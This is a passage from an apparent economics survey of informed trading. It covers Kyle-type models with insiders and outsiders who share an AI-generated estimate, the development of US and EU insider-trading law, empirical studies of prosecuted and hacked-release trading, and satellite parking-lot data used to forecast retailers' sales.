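| 100 | $9,901 | $99 | 99% |

A second informed trader cuts the first one's profit by more than half but reduces noise traders' losses by less than 6%. Those losses fall substantially only when many informed traders compete.

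Holden and Subrahmanyam (1992) showed in *Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition* that rivalry matters more when informed traders can trade repeatedly. A single insider can wait, because nobody else will use the information, but a trader with an equally informed rival has reason to trade early, because the rival may take any profit left for later. Suppose there are two rounds of trading, each with half of the noise orders. Kyle's equations imply that a single insider's trades remove 31% of the uncertainty in the first round and 65% by the end of the second. With two equally informed rivals, the figures are 56% and 85%.

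As the trading rounds become more frequent, the single insider's profit rises towards $100,000, while the rivals reveal almost all their information immediately and their profits shrink towards zero. Vives notes that rivals who dislike risk reveal their information even faster, because they want to trade before the price can move against them.

Rivalry does not always reduce informed traders' profits. *Competition and Collusion Among Strategic Traders Who Face Uncertainty* (Banerjee, Malikov and Prokopev, 2025) models two informed traders who don't know how much noise trading there is, although the dealer does. Orders move prices sharply when noise trading is scarce, so uncertainty about it raises the average price impact the traders expect. Colluding traders respond by cutting their orders sharply. Rivals cut theirs less, because each ignores the cost its orders impose on the other.

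In their equations, if both traders know the value exactly and the variance of noise orders is known, the two earn $50,000 in total when they collude and $47,140 when they compete. If the variance is equally likely to be a tenth or 1.9 times its average, they earn about $33,000 when they collude and about $37,900 when they compete. High profits alone are therefore weak evidence that traders, including trading algorithms, are colluding.

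### Traders who know different things

In Holden and Subrahmanyam's model, the competing informed traders all have the same information. In practice, one fund may have a good estimate of the retailer's sales in shops and another a good estimate of its online sales. In *Strategic Trading When Agents Forecast the Forecasts of Others*, Foster and Viswanathan (1996) let each informed trader have a different signal and found that the correlation between the signals strongly affects both profits and the accuracy of prices.

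A one-round example shows why. Suppose that shop sales and online sales are unrelated and contribute equally to the uncertainty about the share's value, and that one trader knows shop sales while another knows online sales. Each is the only one trading on their information, so each trades like Kyle's single insider on that part of the value. Together they earn $50,000, as much as one insider who knows both parts, and the price removes only 50% of the uncertainty. If both traders had known both parts, together they would have earned $47,140 and the price would have removed 67%.

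With several rounds of trading, traders also learn from each other. The trader who knows shop sales can subtract their own orders from the total and learn more from the rest than the dealer can. According to Vives, this makes both traders cautious, because an aggressive order reveals more to the rival than to the dealer, so each waits for the other to reveal information. Meanwhile, the dealer gradually learns the sum of shop and online sales. Once that sum is nearly known, a high figure for shop sales implies a low one for online sales, so the traders' remaining private information is negatively correlated.

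When several informed traders compete, waiting to trade can make prices less accurate than if one trader held all the information. Vives reports that this happens after a certain time in a continuous version of the model by Back, Cao and Willard. Lambert, Ostrovsky and Panov describe such strategic behaviour as a key obstacle to prices reflecting everything that traders collectively know.

Foster and Viswanathan did not prove that their equilibrium exists. Choi and Larsen (2026) proved it 30 years later in *Existence and convergence of discrete-time Kyle models with multiple insiders*, and also showed that the model approaches the continuous version as trading becomes more frequent. *The Value of Information* (2026) concludes from the continuous version that a researcher can estimate the total value of private information without knowing who holds it, because informed traders' gains come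 entirely from noise traders' losses, however many informed traders there are and however partial their signals.

### An insider facing outsiders with an AI estimate

Combining these models shows what happens when outsiders infer part of what an insider knows. Suppose one insider knows $v$ exactly and $M$ outsiders use the same AI system, which gives them all the estimate $s = v + e$. The error $e$ has mean zero and is unrelated to $v$ or to noise trading. The dealer does not have the estimate, and everyone trades once.

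The reliability of the estimate, $\theta$, is the variance of $v$ divided by the variance of $s$. An estimate with $\theta = 0.5$ has a typical error as large as the original uncertainty, which is $10 for the retailer. With $\theta = 0.9$, the typical error is about $3.33. To keep the algebra short, value is measured from $p_0$, and $\sigma_v$ and $\sigma_u$ are both set to 1. A profit of 1 then corresponds to $100,000 in the retailer example.

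Let the insider's order be $\beta v$ and each outsider's order $\gamma s$. The insider expects the outsiders to buy $M\gamma v$ between them, since their errors average zero, and the best response is

$$\lambda\beta = \frac{1 - M\lambda\gamma}{2}$$

An outsider who sees $s$ estimates the value as $\theta s$, expects the insider to buy $\beta\theta s$, and knows that the other $M - 1$ outsiders will each buy $\gamma s$. The best response is

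$$(M+1)\,\lambda\gamma = \theta\,(1 - \lambda\beta)$$

The solution to these two equations, with $D = 2(M+1) - M\theta$, is

$$\lambda\gamma = \frac{\theta}{D} \qquad \lambda\beta = \frac{M + 1 - M\theta}{D}$$

The dealer again sets $\lambda$ to the covariance of value and total orders divided by the variance of total orders. Write $R$ for $\lambda\beta + M\lambda\gamma$, which turns out to be the share of uncertainty that the price removes. Then

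$$\lambda^2 = R(1 - R) - (M\lambda\gamma)^2\,\frac{1-\theta}{\theta}$$

With both standard deviations at 1, the noise traders' loss is simply $\lambda$. The insider earns $(\lambda\beta)^2/\lambda$, and the outsiders earn the rest.

With one outsider and $\theta = 0.5$, $D$ is 3.5, so $\lambda\gamma$ is 0.143 and $\lambda\beta$ is 0.429. $R$ is then 0.571 and $\lambda$ is 0.474. The insider earns 0.429² / 0.474, or 0.388, and the outsider earns 0.086. The table gives results for other cases.

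| Outsiders | Reliability θ | Insider's profit | Outsiders' total profit | Noise traders' loss | Uncertainty the price removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | n/a | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.388 | 0.086 | 0.474 | 57% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.331 | 0.046 | 0.377 | 65% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.269 | 0.200 | 0.469 | 65% |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.085 | 0.192 | 0.277 | 85% |

A single outsider mostly takes profit from the insider. With $\theta = 0.5$, the insider's profit falls by 0.112, of which the outsider gains 0.086 and the noise traders save only 0.026. Raising $\theta$ to 0.9, which makes the outsider's estimate much better, saves the noise traders only another 0.005. Ten outsiders with the better estimate cut the insider's profit by 83% and the noise traders' loss by 45%, because they compete with one another as well as with the insider.

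In every case the noise traders lose less than they did to the insider alone. They could not have lost more, because under Monteiro and Tourky's limit a single insider who knows everything already takes the most that informed traders can take in one round. New informed traders can only share that amount or reduce it by competing.

### When the insider cannot trade

The result reverses if the law keeps the insider out of the market and nobody else was informed before. The dealer then has no adverse selection to fear, and noise traders lose nothing on average. When outsiders acquire the estimate, each of them buys $\theta s/((M+1)\lambda)$, and the dealer's equation gives

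$$\text{noise traders' loss} = \sqrt{\theta}\,\frac{\sqrt{M}}{M+1}$$

This is the formula for $N$ identical insiders, multiplied by the square root of the estimate's reliability. Noise traders, who previously lost nothing, lose 0.474 to one outsider with $\theta = 0.9$ and a total of 0.273 to ten such outsiders. With $\theta = 0.5$, the losses are 0.354 and 0.203.

The same ten outsiders with an AI system cut the noise traders' loss from 0.500 to 0.277 in a market where an insider was trading, but raise it from zero to 0.273 in a market where nobody was informed. Whether AI inference helps or hurts uninformed traders therefore depends on who was informed before and how many traders have the estimate now.

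When outsiders have a very good estimate, a ban on insider trading does little to protect noise traders. With one outsider at $\theta = 0.9$, they lose 0.469 if the insider trades and 0.474 if the insider can't. The ban transfers the insider's profit to the outsider. It protects noise traders only when outsiders' estimates are poor. With one outsider at $\theta = 0.5$, it reduces their loss from 0.474 to 0.354.

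If the dealer also has the estimate, outsiders can't profit from it, as in the retailer example where everyone could make the inference. Noise traders then lose money only if the insider can trade. In that case, only a fraction $1 - \theta$ of the original variance remains private, so Kyle's formula gives a loss of $\sqrt{1-\theta}/2$, or 0.158 when $\theta = 0.9$.

### Shared errors, borrowing and the cost of models

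The ten outsiders described above all make the same mistake, and their trades build it into the price. With $\theta = 0.9$ and no insider, an estimate that is $5 too high raises the retailer's share price by $4.09 on average. If each outsider used a separate system with unrelated errors, one estimate that was $5 too high would raise the price by only 45 cents. Separate systems would also make the price more informative. With $\theta = 0.5$, the price would remove 77% of the uncertainty, compared with 45% when everyone uses the same system.

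Foster and Viswanathan's model allows for correlated errors but assumes everyone knows how strong the correlation is, which real traders may not. Suppose ten outsiders and the dealer all believe the ten estimates, with $\theta = 0.5$, have unrelated errors, when they all come from one underlying model. The dealer would believe the price's typical error had fallen from $10 to $4.80, but it would be about $8.74. The models also treat one security at a time, so they can't be used to study the same mistake affecting the prices of hundreds of companies at once.

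These models also leave out borrowing. Kyle's insider can buy any quantity without running out of money, and Glosten and Milgrom's dealer can hold unlimited stock. A fund that buys a $100 share with $90 of borrowed money loses all its capital if the price falls by $10, and its lender may then sell the shares regardless of their value. A falling price then causes more selling, which the models rule out by treating noise orders as random.

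Noh (2026), in *A Continuous-Time Kyle Model with Price-Responsive Traders*, relaxed that assumption by adding traders who buy after price rises and sell after falls, and others who do the opposite. The market has one equilibrium close to Kyle's if these traders respond weakly, but if they respond strongly, the equations that guarantee it can break down and several equilibria may be possible. Noh does not model debt, but a borrower whose lender forces a sale after a price fall behaves much like the traders who sell after falls.

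The insider in these models gets the information free, and so do the outsiders in the worked example. *Flexible Information Acquisition in the Kyle Model* (2026) makes the informed trader pay more for a more informative signal, and finds that a normally distributed signal is still the best choice when the value is normally distributed. The worked example can also include a cost, to be weighed against the gain from a better estimate. A lone outsider who improves the estimate from $\theta = 0.5$ to $\theta = 0.9$ gains about $12,100, but if ten outsiders all make the improvement, each gains only about $690. Shimao found a similar decline in simulated markets whose traders were neural networks, where wider adoption of the stronger system reduced the benefit of upgrading to it by 44%.

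Cost also determines the number of outsiders. As in Grossman and Stiglitz's model, more traders buy the information until the profit no longer covers its price. In an example with no insider and $\theta = 0.9$, nobody buys the estimate at $50,000 per company each quarter, and noise traders lose nothing. At $40,000 one outsider buys it, and noise traders lose about $47,400. At $5,000 six outsiders buy it and the loss is about $33,200, and at $1,000 20 outsiders buy it and the loss is about $20,200. In this example, noise traders lose the most when the price is just low enough for one firm to buy the estimate.

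## 1968 to 2025: Insider-trading law and its measured effects

In the models of the 1980s and 1990s, an outsider with a good estimate profits mainly at the expense of the insider if the insider can trade, and of noise traders if the insider can't. Insider-trading law determines which case applies and whether the outsider may trade on the estimate at all.

US insider-trading law grew out of a general ban on fraud. Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 prohibits deception in connection with buying or selling securities, and the SEC implemented it in 1942 with Rule 10b-5. Neither text mentions insider trading, as Manabat points out in *Artificial Insider*, so courts had to explain how trading without saying anything could deceive anyone. In 1968 they relied on investors' expectation of equal access to information, but since 1980 they have required the trader to have breached a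 duty.

### Equal access: Texas Gulf Sulphur

In November 1963 the mining company Texas Gulf Sulphur drilled a hole near Timmins, Ontario, and struck copper and zinc ore along about 600 feet of it. The company kept the result secret while it bought the surrounding land, and drilled a barren hole nearby as a decoy. Over the next four and a half months, several employees and people they had tipped raised their holdings from 1,135 shares to 8,235. They also acquired 12,300 calls (options to buy shares at a fixed price). The shares closed at $18 just after the first hole was drilled, $30.13 on April 10, 1964, and $36.38 on April 16, when the company announced the find. A month later they sold for $58.25.

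In *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur Co.* (1968), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, held that anyone who possesses material inside information must either disclose it to the public or abstain from trading. The court based this rule on the expectation that all investors have "relatively equal access to material information". The company's need for secrecy while it bought land did not excuse the insiders' trades, because they could have stayed out of the market.

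The trial judge had thought a single drill hole too remote from a working mine to be material. The appeals court instead weighed the probability of an event against its size. For example, if the first hole implied a one-in-five chance of a mine that would raise the shares from $18 to $58, that chance would add $8, or 44%, to the value of each share. The court also treated the insiders' purchases as evidence that the result mattered, since some of the buyers had never before bought calls or even the company's shares.

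The court rejected Manne's argument from two years earlier that trading profits are a useful way to pay managers. It called these profits a secret form of pay that comes from uninformed investors, not the company.

Even this ruling gave investors equal access only to facts. The judges treated another investor's better "evaluative capacity" as an ordinary market risk and did not require insiders to share their educated guesses. The Timmins case also contains an early example of an inferred fact. On April 11, two New York newspapers reported a rich strike, apparently because the company had flown its drill cores to the United States for chemical testing. The company replied the next day that such shipments were routine and that nobody could infer the quality of the ore from them. A reader who trusted the newspapers and bought at about $30 the following Monday would have nearly doubled their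 money by mid-May, and the ruling would not have prohibited the trade.

### Breach of duty: Chiarella, Dirks and O'Hagan

*Texas Gulf Sulphur* remained the leading insider-trading ruling for the next decade, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Fair To All People*. The case that ended its dominance also involved inference. Vincent Chiarella worked for a New York financial printer that prepared takeover announcements. Bidders left the targets' names blank or used false ones until the final night of printing, but Chiarella identified the targets from other details in the documents. He bought their shares and made slightly more than $30,000 in 14 months. A jury convicted him on 17 counts, and the Second Circuit upheld the conviction, reasoning that the securities laws guarantee equal access to information.

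The Supreme Court reversed Chiarella's conviction in *Chiarella v. United States* (1980). It said that not all financial unfairness is fraud, and held that silence is fraud only when the trader has a duty to speak. That duty comes from a relationship of trust between the parties to the trade, such as the one between a company's officers and its shareholders. Chiarella had never dealt with the people who sold to him, so he had no duty to speak.

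Three years later the Court extended this reasoning to people who receive tips. In March 1973 a former officer of Equity Funding, an insurance company, told the analyst Raymond Dirks that the company had vastly overstated its assets. Dirks interviewed employees, some of whom confirmed the fraud, and urged the *Wall Street Journal* to expose it, but the paper declined. He also discussed his findings with clients, and five investment advisers sold more than $16 million of Equity Funding securities. The share price fell from $26 to less than $15 in two weeks, the exchange halted trading, and regulators then uncovered the fraud. The SEC, which had received allegations about the company as early as 1971, censured Dirks for passing the information on.

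In *Dirks v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court cleared Dirks and held that someone who receives a tip is barred from trading on it only if the insider breached a duty by giving it and the recipient knows or should know this. The main test of a breach is whether the insider benefits personally, for example by gaining money or a useful reputation, or by making a gift to a friend. The employees who spoke to Dirks wanted to expose a fraud, so they had not breached a duty. The justices worried that a stricter rule would discourage analysts, whose job is to "ferret out and analyze information".

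Dirks's case illustrates both sides of the efficiency argument. His work helped reveal a fraud that might have stayed hidden longer, so it was closer to what Hirshleifer called discovery than to foreknowledge. But the investors who bought $16 million of securities from his clients presumably lost most of their money, because the company soon went into receivership.

*Chiarella* left a gap because a person who stole information from a bidder might owe no duty to the target's shareholders. The SEC closed part of it in 1980 with Rule 14e-3, which covers trading on undisclosed information about tender offers (public bids to buy a company's shares) and requires no breach of duty. The Supreme Court closed much of the rest in *United States v. O'Hagan* in 1997. James O'Hagan, a partner in a law firm whose client was planning a takeover, did not work on the deal and owed the target's shareholders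 no duty, but he traded in the target's securities. Manabat explains that a breach of duty to the source of the information was enough for liability, under what lawyers call the misappropriation theory. The SEC's *High Court Upholds "Misappropriation" Theory of Insider Trading* (1997) reports that the Court also upheld Rule 14e-3 and the mail fraud charges.

The Court based liability on deceiving the source of the information and did not return to equal access. Its opinion, as quoted by The Motley Fool, says that "informational disparity is inevitable in the securities markets". If O'Hagan had told his firm and its client that he planned to trade, he would not have broken Section 10(b), although the investors on the other side of his trades would have been just as badly off. The theory would probably cover Chiarella, who used documents that his employer's clients had supplied in confidence,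 even though he had to deduce the names himself.

### Why an outsider who works something out may trade

An outsider who deduces the retailer's sales from its annual report, its website and a supplier's published results owes no duty to the retailer's shareholders, has received no tip and has deceived no source. No duty arises even if the deduction is nearly as accurate as the finance chief's ledger and just as important to investors. In *Dirks* the Supreme Court noted that even Justice Harry Blackmun, who had wanted to uphold Chiarella's conviction, saw no obligation to disclose information that a trader had obtained honestly through "diligence or acumen".

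Whether a trader can legally act on a conclusion depends on where the inputs came from, not on how revealing the conclusion is. An outsider who reaches the same conclusion using records that a data vendor promised to keep confidential may face legal liability. Regulators later had to consider such cases, as well as those involving related companies and AI models.

Analysts also talk to managers, who may share undisclosed information. Suppose a retailer's head of investor relations mentions that a new warehouse opened two weeks early. Few investors would care about this by itself, but an analyst who already knows the retailer's floor space, discounts and delivery times might conclude from it that sales were strong. Under the mosaic theory, the analyst may trade on that conclusion because none of the undisclosed pieces was material alone.

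The mosaic theory came from disputes over companies' private briefings of analysts, which the Second Circuit considered in *SEC v. Bausch & Lomb* in 1977. In *Elkind v. Liggett & Myers* in 1980, the court accepted that a skilled analyst could assemble minor undisclosed details and public data into a mosaic that reveals something material. Managers do no wrong by supplying the minor details. The theory does not protect an analyst who receives the material fact itself, even one who has also done extensive research. Raj Rajaratnam, who ran the hedge fund Galleon, argued at his 2011 trial that he had traded on a mosaic of research, but prosecutors had recorded calls in which insiders gave him confidential facts, and the jury convicted him.

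### The two rules of 2000

The SEC acknowledged that many lawyers thought the personal-benefit test in *Dirks* protected managers who warned favoured analysts of weak earnings, because those managers often received nothing obvious in return. It responded with Regulation Fair Disclosure (Regulation FD), which requires a company to publish any material nonpublic information it gives to brokers, investment advisers, funds or shareholders who are likely to trade. The company must publish the information simultaneously if the disclosure was intentional and promptly if it was not.

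The SEC received nearly 6,000 comment letters on Regulation FD, most of them from individual investors who supported it. In *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* (2000), the SEC argued that selective disclosure gives some people an advantage that comes from their access to insiders "rather than from their skill, acumen, or diligence". It also argued that managers could use selective disclosure to reward analysts who wrote favourable reports and shut out those who did not. The rule preserved the mosaic theory, so a company may still give an analyst an immaterial detail that happens to complete the analyst's picture of the company.

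Regulation FD reduced the advantage investors could gain from private access to companies but not from better analysis, which probably made good analysis more valuable. It also does not cover ordinary business conversations with customers and suppliers. A supplier may therefore learn of a retailer's orders weeks before investors do, and an analyst who asks the supplier about them is using a channel the rule does not cover.

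In the same release, the SEC settled how closely a trade must be connected to inside information. Insiders sometimes argued that they had known the news but traded for another reason, such as paying a tax bill. Under Rule 10b5-1, people trade "on the basis of" information if they are aware of it when they trade. The rule also offers a defence for trades that an insider arranged before learning the information. If the retailer's finance chief instructs a broker in January to sell 1,000 shares on the first of each month, the April sale can go ahead even if the chief knows by then that the quarter was bad.

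### Possession in European law

European Union law bases insider-trading liability on the information a trader uses, not on the trader's relationships, so regulators do not have to prove a breach of duty or a personal benefit. The Market Abuse Regulation, which has applied since 2016, defines inside information as precise, unpublished information about a company or its securities that would be likely to have a significant effect on the price. People who possess such information may not use it to trade if they know, or ought to know, that it is inside information. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Spector Photo Group* (2009) that someone who trades while in possession of inside information is presumed to have used it unless they can show otherwise.

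The difference between US and European law matters most when information leaks by accident. In 1984 a federal court in Oklahoma cleared the football coach Barry Switzer, who had bought shares after overhearing a company director at a track meet discuss the possible sale of a business. The director had not meant to pass on a tip, so Switzer had no duty to refrain from trading. Under European law, his liability would have depended on whether he knew or should have known that he had heard inside information.

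| How a trader learned the retailer's sales | US, under Rule 10b-5 | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| From working in its accounts department | May not trade | May not trade |
| As a gift from the finance chief | May not trade if aware of the breach | May not trade if aware that it is inside information |
| By overhearing a careless conversation | May usually trade | May not trade if aware that it is inside information |
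| By reasoning from public documents | May trade | May usually trade |

The two systems reach nearly the same result on inference, for different reasons. In the United States, an analyst who trades on such inference breaches no duty. The European regulation does not treat research and estimates based on public data as inside information as such, except for some influential research that the market expects and that moves prices when published. In both systems, an investor with a better model may therefore keep the profits it produces.

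### What prosecuted trades do to prices

Manne's central economic claim was that insiders' trades move prices towards what shares are worth. Researchers normally struggle to test this because they cannot see who is informed, but court files identify the trader, the date and the undisclosed information. In *An Empirical Analysis of Illegal Insider Trading*, Meulbroek (1992) used SEC files from the 1980s. On days when insiders traded, the shares moved an average of 3% more than market movements would explain, in the direction of the undisclosed news. Almost half of the price rise that typically precedes a takeover announcement happened on those days.

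These results support the claim that the market detects informed trading and reacts to it. They do not show how accurate prices would have been if the insiders had stayed out of the market for years. Fishman and Hagerty's model predicts that more analysts would then have followed the companies, an effect that a study of individual trading days cannot measure.

*Chasing Private Information* (Kacperczyk and Pagnotta, 2017) is a much larger study, covering 5,058 trades in 615 companies from 453 SEC cases. An investor who copied the insiders, buying at the opening price on the first day they traded and selling at the opening after the news came out, would have earned more than 40% on good news. The equivalent return on bad news was over 20%. The insiders held this advantage for about seven days on average. On the days they traded, they accounted for more than 10% of the volume in a share and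 more than 30% of the volume in its options.

Kacperczyk and Pagnotta then tested the signals that should, in theory, reveal informed trading. Using a difference-in-differences design, they compared each company's insider-trading days with days about four to seven weeks earlier, and set the change against the change at companies of similar size in the same industry. Six of nine stock-market signals changed significantly, but only one, the range between the day's high and low prices, moved as predicted. Bid-ask spreads narrowed on the days insiders traded, whereas in Glosten and Milgrom's model the dealer widens the spread when more customers are informed.

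One explanation is that insiders choose days when trading is cheap. That cannot fully explain the pattern, because Kacperczyk and Pagnotta also found it among insiders who had received their information within three days of its publication and had little time to choose. The effect came almost entirely from small companies, where insiders may post offers and wait for someone to accept them. The models also assume that dealers know how likely they are to meet an informed trader, but real dealers often don't. A narrow spread is therefore poor evidence that nobody in a market has an information advantage.

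Court files may exaggerate how much insider trading moves markets, because the SEC may notice insiders only when prices or volumes are unusual. To check for this bias, Kacperczyk and Pagnotta looked at cases that began after 2010, when the SEC started paying whistleblowers, whose tips do not depend on market data. They found similar results in these cases and in complex cases covering many companies, where trading in any one company was less likely to have started the investigation.

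These checks reduce the problem but don't remove it, because every case in the sample, however it started, involves someone who got caught. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta found that experienced traders left fainter traces in the market than amateurs, so the best of them may rarely appear in court files. Prosecutors also prefer cases they can win, which tend to involve large profits and clear dates, such as a purchase just before a takeover. A return of 40% in a week therefore describes prosecuted cases rather than insider trading in general.

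### Stolen earnings releases

Thefts of corporate news have also let researchers observe private information directly. Companies send their earnings releases to newswire services before publication, and between 2010 and 2015 hackers broke into several of these services and sold the unpublished releases to traders. The traders had to act before each release came out, often within hours, so they could not wait for a quiet day as an executive sometimes can.

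Akey, Grégoire and Martineau (2022), in *Price Revelation from Insider Trading*, studied the newswire hacking scheme as a natural experiment. The hackers had access to particular newswires at particular times, so they could compare exposed earnings releases with unexposed ones. Trading on the hacked releases caused 15% more of the earnings news to be reflected in prices before publication. The traders used the wording of the releases as well as the numbers. Dealers responded by widening their spreads, as Glosten and Milgrom's model predicts.

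This evidence is cleaner than court files alone because the thieves stole the releases in bulk, so the researchers could compare the releases the traders had with the ones they chose to use. As the theory predicts, prices became more accurate and trading became more expensive for everyone else. But the benefit of more accurate prices was tiny. The stolen news was foreknowledge in Hirshleifer's sense, since it would have reached everyone the same day or soon after, and hardly any lender or manager makes a better decision because a price is right a few hours early.

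### What happens when countries enforce a ban

A ban on insider trading might change how much investors will pay for shares, as Ausubel's model suggests. Economists measure this by the cost of equity, the annual return investors require to hold a company's shares. If a company will pay $5 a share every year indefinitely, investors who require 10% will pay $50 for the share, and investors who require 9% will pay about $55.60. The company therefore raises more money for each share it sells when investors require a lower return.

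Bhattacharya and Daouk (2002), in *The World Price of Insider Trading*, examined 103 countries with stock markets. By the end of the 1990s, 87 of them had insider-trading laws, but only 38 had ever prosecuted anyone. Before 1990, 34 had laws and 9 had prosecuted. Using several measures of the cost of equity and controlling for other influences, they compared each country before and after it passed a law and before and after its first prosecution. The cost of equity showed no detectable change after a law was passed, but fell significantly after the first prosecution.

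In a later paper, *When No Law Is Better Than a Good Law* (2009), the same two economists found that the cost of equity rose in some countries that passed a law and then failed to enforce it. They argued that honest investors obey an unenforced law, which leaves those who ignore it with less competition.

*Insider Trading Restrictions and Analysts' Incentives to Follow Firms* (Bushman, Piotroski and Smith, 2005) used data from 100 countries between 1987 and 2000 and found that more analysts followed companies after a country first enforced its insider-trading law, as Fishman and Hagerty had predicted. *Insider Trading Laws and Stock Price Informativeness* (Fernandes and Ferreira, 2009) used data from 48 countries and found that share prices contained more company-specific information after first enforcement, but mainly in developed markets. In emerging markets, analysts may not have replaced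 the information that insiders' trades used to reveal.

These studies count against Manne's broadest claim, that insider trading makes the whole market work better. They don't refute the narrower claim that insider trading moves prices in the right direction on the days it occurs, since an insider's purchase can do this even while the expectation of such purchases drives away analysts and investors.

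However, the date of a first prosecution is a poor measure of enforcement's effects. Governments choose when to prosecute, and a government that decides to clean up its stock market is likely to improve accounting rules, courts and access for foreign investors around the same time. Controls can account for only some of these reforms. A single case is also little evidence of how likely the next offender is to be caught. The cost of equity is hard to measure too, because the returns investors require cannot be observed directly. When investors start to require a lower return, share prices rise, so measured returns over the following months can be higher even though the cost of equity has fallen.

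### How much advantage remains in lawful insider trades

Corporate insiders may trade their own company's shares as long as they are not aware of material nonpublic information, and in the United States they must report these trades. Executives could often wait weeks to report until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 cut the limit to two business days.

*Insiders' Information Advantage* (Contreras, Fidrmuc and Kozhan, 2025) examines how insiders traded after earnings announcements, both before and after this 2002 change. Before 2002, insiders who sold were exploiting material news that the public did not yet have. There has been little sign of this since. Insiders still profit from selling, but the paper attributes the profit to short-term mispricing after the results come out. It separates the two sources of profit by looking at short sellers, who borrow shares and sell them in the hope of buying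 them back more cheaply. Heavy short selling is a sign that outsiders also think the market has misjudged published news. Insiders still bought on foreknowledge after 2002, but such purchases were rare and small.

If this is right, most insiders' remaining legal advantage is a better understanding of public information. An outsider with a good model can compete on analysis in a way that was never possible with the ledger.

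Prearranged trading plans under Rule 10b5-1 were the main suspected loophole. Until 2023 an executive could adopt a plan and sell under it almost immediately. The *Wall Street Journal* estimated in 2022 that insiders who sold within 60 days of adopting a plan made $500 million more than they would have by waiting three months. In December 2022 the SEC imposed a cooling-off period of at least 90 days for officers and directors, banned most overlapping plans, and required insiders to certify that they had no material nonpublic information when they adopted a plan.

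*Insider Trading After the 2022 Rule 10b5-1 Amendment* (Kim, Kim and Rajgopal, 2025) examined 174,634 sales by officers and directors from 2021 to 2024. The share of planned sales made within 90 days of the plan's adoption fell from 31.1% to 1.7%. Insiders became less likely to sell under a plan before their company missed its earnings forecast. Price impact also fell on the day of the sale, before other investors could know that an insider was selling. This is evidence that the sales contained less information, not only that investors trusted them more.

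Planned sales fell slightly, from 52.5% to 50.3% of all insider sales. Insiders who had previously sold soon after adopting a plan cut their use of plans by 8.6 percentage points more than others. Their unplanned sales did not increase much, so most of the decline was a real reduction in selling rather than a shift to sales outside plans. They continued to make some well-timed sales outside plans, however. Insiders can also profit by cancelling a plan before good news, and shares tended to rise after such cancellations. Rule 10b-5 covers only purchases and sales, so a decision not to sell is difficult to prosecute.

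On average, shares did 0.4% worse than expected in the 30 days after an insider's sale. That is roughly $1,300 on the median planned sale of about $335,000. The prosecuted traders had information worth far more, 20% or 40%. The average includes many sales that executives made to pay for a house or diversify their savings, so it can be small even if a few sales were very profitable.

Kim and colleagues also found that prices became less efficient after the amendment at companies whose insiders had relied most on quick sales. They measured efficiency with a variance ratio, which compares the variance of price changes over 15 seconds with the variance over 5 seconds. If price changes are unpredictable, the 15-second variance should be three times as large, so the ratio should equal one after adjusting for the difference in time. After the amendment, the ratio at the affected companies moved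 further from one.

That is consistent with Manne's argument that insiders' sales carry information into prices, but it is weak support. A pattern that lasts a few seconds is little evidence of whether a share price reflects news that the public will receive in a month. The ratio also responds to ordinary trading frictions, such as prices bouncing between bid and ask. A stronger test would measure whether these companies' share prices now move more when earnings come out, because if insiders had stopped selling on bad news, more of that news would reach the market only with the announcement.

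## 2011 to 2025: Satellite images, card data and who gained from them

Insider-trading law allows outsiders to estimate a retailer's sales, and since 2011 they have been able to buy much of the data they need to do so. In the first quarter of that year RS Metrics, a US data company, started selling daily counts of the cars outside large retailers' stores. Sam Walton, the founder of Walmart, used to fly over car parks to see how busy his stores were. Satellites and image-recognition software made it possible to count cars at tens of thousands of stores at once. Researchers know which companies RS Metrics covered and when coverage began, so they can compare those companies before and after some investors gained access to the counts. Car counts have therefore become a standard way to test whether alternative data narrow the gap between informed and uninformed traders.

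### From a photograph to a forecast

At 11:03 a.m. on September 19, 2016, a satellite photographed a Target store in Richmond, California. RS Metrics, which uses software to count cars and human analysts to check the counts, recorded 146 cars in 540 spaces, so the car park was 27% full. Katona, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *On the Capital Market Consequences of Big Data*, describe how such photographs become a forecast. They averaged each store's counts over the quarter, then added up the averages for the 1,210 Target stores with images from both that quarter and the same quarter a year earlier. Comparing the same quarter removes seasonal swings, and comparing the same stores prevents new openings from looking like better business. The stores had 156,977 cars in 595,340 spaces, a fill rate of 26.4%, down about 2.1% from 26.9% a year earlier.

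Fill rates predicted sales, though not precisely. Across 650 sets of quarterly results, a retailer whose fill-rate growth was one standard deviation (4.9 percentage points) higher had sales growth about 0.8 points higher at its existing stores, where growth averaged 1.3%. By that estimate, the fall in Target's fill rate from the year before lowered its expected sales growth by about a third of a point. Falls in the fill rate were nearly three times as informative about sales as rises.

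A sales forecast is useful to a trader only if it differs from what other investors expect, because a share price moves on results day in response to the earnings surprise, the gap between the results and what the market expected. The correlation between fill-rate growth and sales growth was 0.38, so fill rates account for about 15% of the variation in sales growth. Their correlation with the share's return around the results was only 0.12, which accounts for about 1.5% of the variation. Someone who used a car count to bet on a single retailer would depend mostly on luck, but traders who can spread their bets over many retailers and quarters can profit from the data.

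Part of the error comes from the images. RS Metrics covered 58% of the average retailer's stores, and satellites cannot see underground or multi-storey car parks. They pass overhead once, between late morning and early afternoon, so they miss evening shoppers. Clouds, trees and shadows also hide cars.

Vendors negotiate prices privately. Katona and colleagues estimate that access costs hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, not including the cost of turning the counts into forecasts. The typical customers are hedge funds. Christina Zhu, an accounting professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, told Knowledge at Wharton that at least a fifth of hedge funds managing more than $1 billion have several people whose job is to find alternative data and work out how it relates to earnings.

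### What data buyers gained from other investors

Katona and colleagues had 4.7 million daily observations of 67,078 stores belonging to 44 US retailers, from 2011 to 2017. They tested a strategy of buying shares in the 25% of retailers whose parking lot fill rates had grown most and short selling the 25% whose rates had grown least. Over the three days around earnings announcements, the shares bought beat the market by about 1.6%, and the shorted shares trailed it by almost 3% after deducting the fees for borrowing them.

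Only a large investor could profit from this. At those rates, a fund with $1 million of purchases and $1 million of short sales would make about $46,000 a quarter, or $185,000 a year, which would not cover a $300,000 subscription. With $10 million on each side, it would make about $1.8 million a year before trading costs.

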